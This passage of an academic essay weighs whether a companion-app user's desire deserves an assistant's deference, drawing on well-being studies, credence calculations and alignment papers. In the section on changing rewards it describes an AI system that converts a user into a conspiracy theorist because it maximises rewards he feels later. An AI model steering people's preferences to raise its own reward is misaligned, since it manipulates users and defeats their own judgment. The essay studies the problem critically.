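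This is only rough evidence of wanting in Berridge's sense, since people can be sad when a holiday ends without craving another. Participants received £12 an hour, so their attendance is weak evidence of how much they wanted to come. The researchers also tested behavior by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The rate was highest for moderately warm versions, but the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall.

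### From the trial to the eight o'clock decision

The most useful result for the companion-app example is that repeated use of a warm chatbot increased people's interest in having more of it. A designer who sees the user open the app on 80 evenings therefore has some reason to suspect that the earlier use contributed to the later use.

The trial is much weaker evidence about whether the user would be better off phoning the friend. It compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so if both kept people from their friends equally, the comparison would not show it. Its conversations also lasted only 5 to 10 minutes, which leaves most of an evening free, while the app user may spend the whole evening on the app.

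Averages can also hide harm. If a warm chatbot made one person in ten worse off by 0.3 standard deviations and everyone else better off by 0.03, the average effect would be close to zero. A designer who saw only that average couldn't tell whether a particular user was among those harmed.

However, an activity that brings no benefit isn't necessarily harmful. A month of reading detective novels probably wouldn't improve anyone's score on a depression questionnaire either, but few people would conclude that the desire to read them counts for nothing. Clinical scales are good at detecting illness, but most harmless pleasures wouldn't improve people's scores on them.

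### Happiness as a tie-breaker

Gruber and Mullainathan used happiness data to distinguish between the rational and time-inconsistent models of smoking, which data on smokers' choices had not done. If smokers are rational, a cigarette tax can only make them worse off, because anyone who would gain by smoking less could have cut down already. If they are time-inconsistent and know it, the tax may make them happier by helping them keep their resolutions.

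The data came from national surveys covering about 36,000 people in the United States between 1973 and 1998 and about 100,000 in Canada between 1985 and 1998. States and provinces had raised their taxes at different times. The researchers could not simply compare smokers with non-smokers, because a tax changes who smokes, and former smokers may be among the people it helps. They instead used age, income, education and similar facts to predict each person's chance of smoking. They then estimated

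unhappy = … + γ · (tax × predicted chance of smoking) + …

where the omitted terms allow for the state, the year and the person's characteristics. The coefficient γ measures how differently a tax rise affects likely smokers and likely non-smokers.

In the United States, a 10-cent rise in the cigarette tax reduced the chance of being "not too happy" by about 1.6 percentage points for someone certain to smoke, compared with someone certain not to. In Canada, a rise of 10 Canadian cents reduced unhappiness by about half a percentage point. Beer, gasoline and general sales taxes had no similar effect, so the result does not seem to come from how governments spent the money.

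Gruber and Mullainathan calculate that a 50-cent tax would make Americans who are likely to smoke as happy as everyone else, and that cutting smoking by 60% would remove all unhappiness among them. They defend the size of the effect by pointing out how much smoking hurts many smokers' lives, but it is hard to believe that cigarettes account for all of a smoker's unhappiness.

The timing of surveys is also a problem. A rational smoker who cuts down because of a tax suffers at first and feels better later. She would not have chosen this, since to her the later gain doesn't make up for the suffering, but a survey taken two years after the tax would record only the gain. The rational model can therefore also predict happier smokers. To address this, Gruber and Mullainathan compared consecutive Canadian surveys and found that unhappiness among likely smokers fell soon after taxes rose. But the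 surveys were at least a year apart, which may be long enough for withdrawal to pass, and they accept that the test is not decisive. In the published version of the paper, they conclude only that the effects of cigarette taxes on welfare are "far more complex" than simple rational models might predict.

Even so, the method is sound in principle. The two models differ on a factual question, whether smokers carry out their own long-run plans, and happiness can be evidence about that. Concluding that a smoker's desire for a cigarette deserves no weight is a further step. Someone who thinks the desire deserves some weight can accept that the tax made the smoker happier and add that it also frustrated her desire, which the survey did not measure.

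### Paying people to leave social media

An experiment avoids some of these problems, because researchers can randomly assign people to give something up. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The people who left spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. Their reported well-being improved, they knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarized. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

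Economists often measure the benefit of a free service by how much money people would demand to give it up. After four weeks off Facebook, people valued it less, so their earlier valuations may have been too high. In an earlier version of their paper, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) judged that any bias was probably minor compared with Facebook's large benefit. In the published abstract, they instead emphasize that traditional measures may overstate the benefit.

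*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one. Everyone reported how often they had recently felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041, though the Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

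Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd, a little over a fifth of the average benefit of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, and those who did were willing to leave for $25 a week, so heavier or more attached users might respond differently.

The effect of giving something up also depends on what replaces it. Phone records showed that people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. If an assistant stopped suggesting the companion app, the user might spend those evenings watching short videos until midnight instead of phoning the friend.

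### Choosing a measure

Leaving Facebook before the 2018 elections made people happier and less informed, and gave them more time with friends. Whether they were better off depends on what well-being is. Hedonists, who think it consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, will say they were. Objective-list theorists think some things, usually including knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, so they have to weigh the lost knowledge against the extra time with friends. Desire theorists will ask how much people wanted to follow the news and how much they wanted to be in a better mood.

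People could disagree about the chatbot trial in the same way. Participants who used warm versions rated the chatbot about 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from "tool" to "friend".

| Theory of well-being | What matters most in the chatbot trial | A likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Mood after conversations | A small gain that fades |
| Desire satisfaction | Growing attachment and sadness at the end | A gain while the chatbot is available and a loss when it is withdrawn |
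| Objective list | People seeing a warm chatbot as more like a friend than a cold one | A loss, if software cannot be a friend |

This creates a circularity in using well-being to test whether a desire has authority. For a simple desire theorist, satisfying the user's desire for the app is itself part of his well-being. A mood questionnaire leaves that part out, so relying on it assumes that the desire does not count. If we add a term for satisfied desires to the measure, we assume that it does. We can write this as

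well-being = mood + k · (satisfied desires)

Experiments can show how an evening on the app affects mood and which desires it satisfies, but they cannot determine k, which is where the honoring and denying models differ.

One might try to estimate k by asking people what matters to them. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot did something like this in 2014, when they asked thousands of Americans to choose between imaginary options that differed in aspects of well-being, 136 in all. They used the choices to work out how much weight each aspect should have. Happiness and life satisfaction scored highly, as did the well-being of one's family and living according to one's values. This is a sensible way to build an index that respects people's priorities, but the weights are preferences too, so using them to show that preferences have authority assumes the conclusion.

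The circularity matters less when the theories of well-being agree. If a year of evenings on the app left people miserable, friendless and unable to do most of what they wanted, hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists would all say the app had been bad for them. A designer could then act without choosing between the theories. Experiments so far have found nothing that clear. The effects are a few hundredths of a standard deviation, small enough that the verdict can easily depend on which theory the designer uses.

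### The experience machine

Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument against measuring a life by how it feels. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains and seem to write a great novel or make a friend, without knowing it was an illusion. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we do and are. If he is right, the people in the tanks could get the highest possible scores on a happiness survey while their lives lacked something important that the survey didn't measure.

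Critics reply that people may refuse to plug in because they prefer the life they already have. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking people to imagine learning that they were already in an experience machine. When he said nothing about their real life, nearly half chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's argument, since people who cared above all about reality should have wanted to leave. But it doesn't show that hedonism is right, because many people wanted to leave without being promised more happiness.

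Unlike someone in the machine, the companion app's user knows he is talking to software. But suppose he and his neighbor have identical mood charts for the year, though he spent his evenings with the app and she spent hers talking to a friend. A hedonist must say the two years were equally good for them. Anyone who thinks the neighbor had something he lacked is relying on a judgment about friendship that the charts do not contain. Even if the app made him slightly happier than calling a friend would have, that alone would not show his desire for the app deserved more weight than his desire to call.

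### Giving up happiness on purpose

Some people knowingly choose to be less happy. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo discusses Daniel Hausman's example of Jill, who would rather have wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. Applying Heathwood's distinction between attraction and behavioral desire to preferences like hers, he argues that her attraction to the wine is closely connected to her welfare, while her behavioral preference for water is closely connected to her choice. He adds that a perfectly rational person may prefer to suffer some harm in someone else's place, and need not be better off when that preference is satisfied.

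Suppose a doctor leaves a comfortable practice to work in a refugee camp. She expects to be lonelier and more anxious, and after two years every questionnaire shows that she is. If long-run well-being decided which desires had authority, her desire to help would have none, which almost nobody would accept. Her scores show how much the work reduced her well-being, but she may still have had an excellent reason to do it.

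A defender of well-being data can answer that the test applies only to desires that aim at one's own good. The doctor wanted to help other people, while the app user presumably wants a pleasant evening, so the doctor's case does not show that his well-being is irrelevant. This reply seems right, and it answers the most obvious counterexamples. But a designer would then have to find out what the user wants from the app. If he is using it to practice Portuguese so he can talk to his dying grandmother, his mood over the year is a poor guide to whether his evenings were worth it.

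### Adaptation and the meaning of a score

Even someone who cares only about happiness has to decide whether a happiness rating of 7 means the same today as it did three years ago. In 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared lottery winners, people paralyzed in accidents, and a control group. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls and took less pleasure in everyday activities such as eating breakfast. The accident victims were less happy than the controls but still rated themselves above the middle of the scale. Later studies that followed people over time found that serious disability often lowers life satisfaction for years, so adaptation is far from complete.

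When scores do recover, people may feel as good as they once did, or they may have changed what they count as good. Health researchers call the second change response shift. An app user who has rarely seen friends for three years might still rate his life at 7 because he no longer remembers what an 8 was like. Asking him to rate his earlier life again might help, but his answer would depend on his memory of it.

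Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019 that most happiness data cannot show which of two groups is happier on average. By their argument, a survey of 100 people who use the app and 100 who phone friends might not show which group is happier.

| Answer | App users | Callers |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 25 | 20 |
| Pretty happy | 45 | 60 |
| Very happy | 30 | 20 |

If the three answers score 0, 1 and 2, the app users average 1.05 and the callers 1.00. But the answers only rank people by happiness. Perhaps being very happy is just slightly better than being pretty happy, so that the scores should be 0, 1 and 1.2. The callers then average 0.84 and the app users 0.81. Bond and Lang showed that similar changes of scale could reverse several of the best-known findings about happiness, including those on income, marriage and disability.

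Others have defended the data. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied that many of these reversals happen only if people use the scale in implausibly uneven ways. Le-Yu Chen and colleagues suggested comparing the median person in each group, because stretching or squeezing the scale does not change who is in the middle. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer tested the usual assumptions using the time people take to answer, since someone close to the border between two answers tends to hesitate. The assumptions sometimes failed, but the conclusions drawn from them mostly held up.

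These replies justify some confidence in clear results. The cigarette-tax study's results are fairly clear. In both countries, the estimated share of likely smokers who were very happy rose and the share who were unhappy fell. Average happiness would therefore rise under any scoring that keeps the three answers in order, though only the fall in unhappiness was statistically clear. Bond and Lang could still object that people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are.

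### What the critics' predictions risk

Some critics of the companion app deny its authority because of what they think it does to people, and well-being data can test their predictions. Hershock, for example, thinks digital platforms reinforce the cravings they satisfy. The chatbot trial supports a modest version of this claim, since a month of warm conversations increased interest in more of them and a single conversation did not. If the month had made no difference either, he would have had to look for another mechanism or drop the claim about chatbots like these.

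The case is weaker for the claim that users feel drawn to the chatbot without enjoying it. This may be true of some of the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, but it does not fit the larger group whose liking and wanting rose together. The average difference was also close to zero, which counts against the prediction that a warm manner makes people depressed within a month. These results do not rule out harm from several hours of use a night over several years.

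A better test would take people who already use a companion app in the evenings and lock it for a random half of them for six months. Researchers would record how participants spent their evenings, how lonely they were, and how much they enjoyed the app and felt drawn to it. If the locked-out group saw more of their friends and became less lonely, that would support critics who think the app replaces better company. If they were also relieved within days that they no longer had to choose, that would suggest they had been failing to keep their own resolutions, as the time-inconsistent smoker does. Even then, Heathwood could count each evening with the app that they found appealing as a small good.

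The trial might also find that people who kept the app were just as calm and sociable as the others and still enjoyed it. Critics who predicted craving, isolation or broken resolutions should then withdraw those objections, at least for typical users. Someone who thinks conversation with software is not worth wanting could keep her view, because she never predicted that it would make anyone unhappy.

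## Combining the evidence and acting while the question is open

The designer of the companion-app assistant could by now have a log, an interview, a record of regrets and a year of mood scores for one user. She still has to decide at eight o'clock whether to offer the app. Before she looks at the new evidence, she is 80% confident that the user's desire for the app has authority. Offering the app is worth +1 if the desire has authority and −3 if it doesn't, so the expected value of offering it is +0.2.

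### Updating on regret

Suppose the user later regrets having wanted the app. If the designer expects such regret for 60% of desires that lack authority and 20% of those that have it, the same rates at which she expected people to disown a desire, her credence that this desire has authority again falls to 4/7, or about 57%. Offering the app is then worth 4 × 4/7 − 3, or about −0.71, so she has the assistant stay silent.

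A colleague who also starts at 80% thinks the regret comes from shame. The user's family despises idle talk, so he would feel the same regret whether or not his desire had authority. For this colleague, the credence stays at 80%, and offering the app is still worth +0.2.

Even a weak assumption about regret can change the designer's decision. She stops offering the app once her odds fall below 3 to 1, so regret will change her decision if she thinks it is more than a third likelier when a desire lacks authority than when it has authority. A 27% chance of regret in the first case and a 20% chance in the second would be enough.

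People who share such an assumption can settle a practical dispute that another 10,000 evenings of logged choices would not resolve. If both designers accept the 60% and the 20%, regret lowers the first designer's credence from 70% to about 44%, and its absence raises it to about 82%. The second designer's credence moves from 80% to about 57% or 89%. They still have different credences, but both will now offer the app to a user without regrets and keep the assistant silent for a user who has them.

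### When several signs agree

Suppose the user also says on reflection that he would rather not want the app, and his well-being falls over the year. If each of the three signs is three times as likely when the desire lacks authority, and the signs are independent given the desire's status, the designer's odds that it has authority fall to 4 to 27, a credence of about 13%.

But a single cause may have produced all three signs. Someone who becomes depressed for reasons unrelated to the app may score badly on well-being, regret most of what he does and disown most of what he wants. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 10% chance of such a cause, and that it would produce all three signs whether or not the desire has authority. The probability of seeing them is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6³, or about 0.294, if the desire lacks authority, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³, or about 0.107, if it has authority. The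 ratio is only about 2.7, compared with 27 for independent signs.

| Evidence against the desire | Credence that it has authority | Worth of offering the app |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | +0.20 |
| Regret alone | 57% | −0.71 |
| Three independent signs | 13% | −2.48 |
| Three signs, with a 10% chance of a common cause | 59% | −0.63 |

A small chance of a common cause has this large an effect because three independent signs would all appear against a desire that has authority only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). When all three do appear, depression is a much more likely explanation than coincidence.

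Arguments from the wisdom of crowds have the same weakness. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, the probability that a majority vote is correct approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that the basic theorem assumes voters who judge independently and are right more often than wrong, conditions that real voters almost never meet. Three signs would also provide only three votes. If each were right 60% of the time and all were independent, the majority would be right about 65% of the time. The theorem also requires that there be a correct answer, so it doesn't help someone who doubts that there is any fact about which desires have authority.

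The designer can check whether the user's regrets share a cause. If he regrets his phone calls as much as his evenings on the app, his regret probably reflects his mood. If his depression lifts and he still regrets the evenings on the app but not the calls, she can give that regret more weight.

Agreement among the signs has another use, even if they aren't independent. A follower of Korsgaard relies on reflection and a hedonist on well-being, so if the signs agree, a designer can act without deciding which view is right. She still won't persuade a critic who thinks conversation with software is not worth wanting, whatever its effects.

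### Evidence that the assistant helped to produce

Suppose the designer has the assistant offer the app every evening, and after a year the user is attached to it, endorses it and has no regrets. The year of use may itself have produced these attitudes. Kirk and colleagues found that a month of warm conversations increased people's interest in having more of them. If a year of use leads most people to endorse the app whether or not their original desire had normative authority, the user's endorsement should not change the designer's credence that his did. Had the assistant stayed silent, the user might have gone back to phoning his friend and been just as glad of that.

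Asking questions can also change the answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that eliciting a preference already intervenes in it. They cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people liked a medical treatment better when researchers described it by its survival rate than by the equivalent death rate. An assistant may similarly get a different answer if it asks how much the user enjoys the app than if it asks how much sleep he loses to it. Kanwal and Tran conclude that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, nobody can tell a system that respects people from one that gains their compliance by shaping what they want.

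Designers can partly correct for this. They could interview users before the assistant makes any suggestions, then switch the suggestions off for a random half. Comparing the groups a year later would show how much of the endorsement the suggestions had produced, but not which group had the better view of their evenings.

### Rewards that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem. It has the usual states, actions and transition rule, but it adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes whatever affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule is now

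T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action can change both the person's situation and how they judge it.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out not wanting to see them, and the first exposure is worth −100 to him. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his rewards as he feels them, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, and each one after that adds another 100. Its best policy is therefore to convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. The converted Bob would want the system to always show him conspiracy theories, although the original Bob would want it never to do so.

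Letting the original Bob decide can entrench the preferences he started with, a problem Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers measured his preferences, a system that served those preferences would keep him one. If he later changed his mind, it would try to change it back. A system that looks only one step ahead is no safer in general, since some harmful influence, such as clickbait, is rewarded immediately.

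Most readers will feel that the converted Bob's opinion deserves less weight. But Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome. Suppose Bob dreads exercise, but after one unpleasant class he comes to love it, and his enthusiasm fades whenever he stops going. The values are still −100 and +100, yet many people would now side with the later Bob. The numbers therefore don't show which Bob the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the designers know every reward function and how each one changes, so the difficulty doesn't come from poor measurement.

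They compare eight objectives that a system might pursue when preferences change, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of their own proposals accepts only policies that score at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. This protects both Bobs, but in Bob's case only doing nothing passes. If the companion-app designer applied the same rule to her two models, the assistant would have to stay silent even if she were 99% sure that the desire had authority, because speaking would score worse than silence under the model that denies it.

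Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change. That is a fair point, though a friend who helps Bob usually relies on their own opinion of conspiracy theories.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and that designers should therefore control how. They propose a system that estimates what a person's true well-being consists in and tries to improve it, subject to five constraints. The system should avoid creating lasting conflict among the person's urges, goals, identity and values. The person should endorse the outcome in retrospect. The system should also limit how far it shifts their preferences, avoid worsening factual errors that those preferences depend on, and keep their options open when its estimate of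 what they want is uncertain.

For the limit on influence, they compare the person's expected preferences with the assistant and under some baseline:

Δ(t) = distance between expected θ with the assistant and expected θ under the baseline, at time t

Designers cap Δ(t) at each time and its sum over all times. Suppose the user's chance of choosing the app would stay at 0.80 without suggestions, but rises to 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 over three weeks with them. The values of Δ(t) are then 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. They add up to 0.12, so a total limit of 0.10 would rule this policy out.

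The limit on influence is a useful addition to the requirement of endorsement, because the converted Bob would look back on his conversion with approval, and only the limit might have prevented it. But the limit applies equally to good and bad changes. If the app user already has a compulsion, an assistant that helped him overcome it could exceed the limit just as easily as one that made it worse. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline for cases such as addiction, and suggest that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor instead. They also accept that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes are improvements. Their "true well-being" includes both flourishing and satisfied preferences, so someone also has to decide how much each contributes.

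### Ways to act at eight o'clock

The designer has been choosing whichever option has the higher expected value across the two models. This is an instance of a more general rule, "maximize expected choiceworthiness", which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend and Steingrüber and Baum discuss. The rule gives an answer at any credence and uses everything the designer believes, but it requires her to measure the stakes of both models on one scale. If feeding a craving were a further harm in the denying model, so that helping came to −6 instead of −3, she would need a credence above 86%, and at 80% she would keep the assistant silent. She also has to accept some bad outcomes. If the 80% applies separately to each of 1,000 similar users, offering the app to all of them serves about 200 desires that lack authority.

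Alternatively, she could prefer help that is easy to undo. Suppose she must choose between a fixed arrangement in which the assistant offers the app every evening for a year and a flexible one that she can end after the first evening. At +0.2 an evening, the fixed arrangement is worth 73. Under the flexible one, she can stop if the user regrets the first evening, which she thinks is 28% likely. If he doesn't, her credence rises to 8/9 and each later evening is worth about 0.56. The expected value of a later evening is therefore 0.72 × 0.56, or 0.4, and the flexible arrangement is worth about 146 over the year. For the colleague who attributes regret to shame, both arrangements are worth 73.

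An arrangement can be easy to cancel and still change the person in ways that are hard to undo. The user can close the app on any evening, but after three years he may no longer want to. Kanwal and Tran therefore say that a system meant to preserve people's options must also consider how it affects their beliefs and preferences. Doing nothing can also be irreversible. Without the app, a lonely user who would have practiced conversation on it may give up on company. A strong preference for reversible help would also make the assistant a poor adviser about marriage or children.

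The assistant could also ask the user what he wants and tell him what it knows. It might mention that he was still talking to the app at two in the morning last Tuesday, and ask whether he would like to phone his friend first. This corrects factual mistakes and leaves the decision to him, though he may remain torn even when informed. If his answer is as informative as regret, having it before the evening starts raises the designer's expected value from 0.2 to 0.4, so asking is worthwhile as long as it annoys him by less than 0.2. Asking every night would probably annoy him more than that, and at eight o'clock the question may remind him of the app.

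Finally, the assistant could do whatever the user chooses. This avoids paternalism, or interfering with people or steering them for their own good against their wishes. But the assistant will then serve compulsions whenever users act on them. If Frankfurt's unwilling addict asked for the drug, the assistant would order it. The rule can also be unclear about which choice to follow when a user's choices conflict. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

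An assistant that refuses requests risks the opposite error. Steingrüber and Baum discuss an assistant that won't buy meat because of its designers' values, and argue that it doesn't coerce the user if he can easily buy meat himself or switch to another assistant, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce anyone. It might coerce him if everyone had to shop through the same assistant. By this standard, an assistant that never suggests the companion app leaves its user free to open it, while a phone that blocked the app would not. Even without coercion, he may reasonably resent an assistant that treats him as if he can't be trusted to decide how to spend his evenings.

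To include both kinds of error in the example, suppose the user asks for the app and refusing would wrong him by 2, whatever the status of his desire. If c is the designer's credence, complying is worth 4c − 3 and refusing is worth −2, so the assistant should comply if c is above 25%. She and the colleague who started at 70% will both have the assistant open the app on request, though they disagree about whether it should suggest the app. If the three signs against the desire were independent, her credence would be 13% and the assistant should refuse. With a 10% chance that the signs have a common cause, her credence would be 59% and the assistant should comply.

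### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that designers should align each system with standards suited to its social role instead of relying on a theory of desire, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They think much current training already does something like this, because raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they want it for themselves.

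For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest a good human assistant as the ideal. Such an assistant admits to being unsure what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It respects their values and lets those values change, but does not manipulate them. It also considers other people, and may refuse to help someone harm them.

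This approach is attractive partly because people can agree on how an assistant should behave while disagreeing about why. For example, a bartender serves customers without asking whether wanting a drink is a reason to have one, and stops serving them when they are drunk. Followers of Scanlon and followers of Schroeder could both accept a rule that an assistant may open a companion app on request but must not send reminders after ten. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on such rules much more easily than on how to rank everyone's preferences or every possible outcome.

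But the ideal already gives some of a person's motives more authority than others, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. A company that sells companion apps might instead say that a good companion is there whenever someone wants it. Choosing between these descriptions of the role requires a view about whether that desire is worth serving.

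The same question arises when we ask what makes an agreement fair. One answer is that everyone should gain from it, starting from a fair bargaining position. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a more demanding standard, taken partly from Scanlon, that designers should be able to justify a system's rules to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Suppose the user objects to the ban on late reminders because he wants them. Whether his objection is reasonable may depend on whether wanting the reminders gives him any reason to have them. Scanlon would look for something else in favor of the reminders, while Schroeder could count the desire itself as the source of a reason.

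When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the rules they would hypothetically agree to. They add that if a system has little effect on outsiders, each person can have one that suits their own goals. The companion app mainly affects its user, apart from the friend who misses the calls, so this approach would largely return the decision to the user. But if he wants one thing at breakfast and another at eight o'clock, he still has to decide which desire should determine the rules.

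Standards can also become outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how alignment affects whole populations whose values change through cultural drift, generational change or sudden shifts in their environment. If most people grow up with companion apps, they may come to approve of reminders that their parents would have banned, and the apps may have helped cause that change.

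### The case for democratic procedures

If the designer can't show that her answer about authority is correct, she might still get it from a process that gives her the right to act on it. As Steingrüber and Baum describe the idea, disagreement among reasonable people leaves us unsure which rules an AI system should follow, so we can't justify the rules by proving them right. Democratic procedures are meant to justify them politically instead.

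Such procedures might produce better rules, because people often know what is good for them. They might also make the rules legitimate, by giving everyone who lives under them a say. Steingrüber and Baum find the second argument stronger when a system could coerce people, but think its supporters must show that an AI system's rules can coerce users, that this coercion would be unjustified without a vote, that a vote could justify it, and that letting experts choose the rules would not solve the problem equally well. Experts might solve it by making sure people can choose among several assistants with different rules, or by using expected choiceworthiness to justify the rules they pick.

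People can also reasonably disagree about the procedure itself, including who votes, how to count the votes and what arguments are allowed. A vote on the voting rules would raise the same problem again. If everyone had to agree, they might settle only on rules too weak to be useful. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that some mixture of expert judgment and public participation, with safeguards against AI monopolies, may work best.

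Suppose, then, that a citizens' assembly hears from users, doctors and philosophers, and votes 60 to 40 that assistants may suggest companion apps before ten in the evening. The designer has a good reason to follow that rule, even if she would have voted against it, and she no longer has to impose her own 80% on thousands of strangers. The vote gives the assembly's decision authority over designers, but it doesn't show that any user's desire has authority. Each member still had to decide whether a user's wanting the app counts in its favor, or vote on some other ground, such as privacy or freedom of choice. Someone who voted with the minority can accept that the assembly had the right to decide and still think it decided wrongly.
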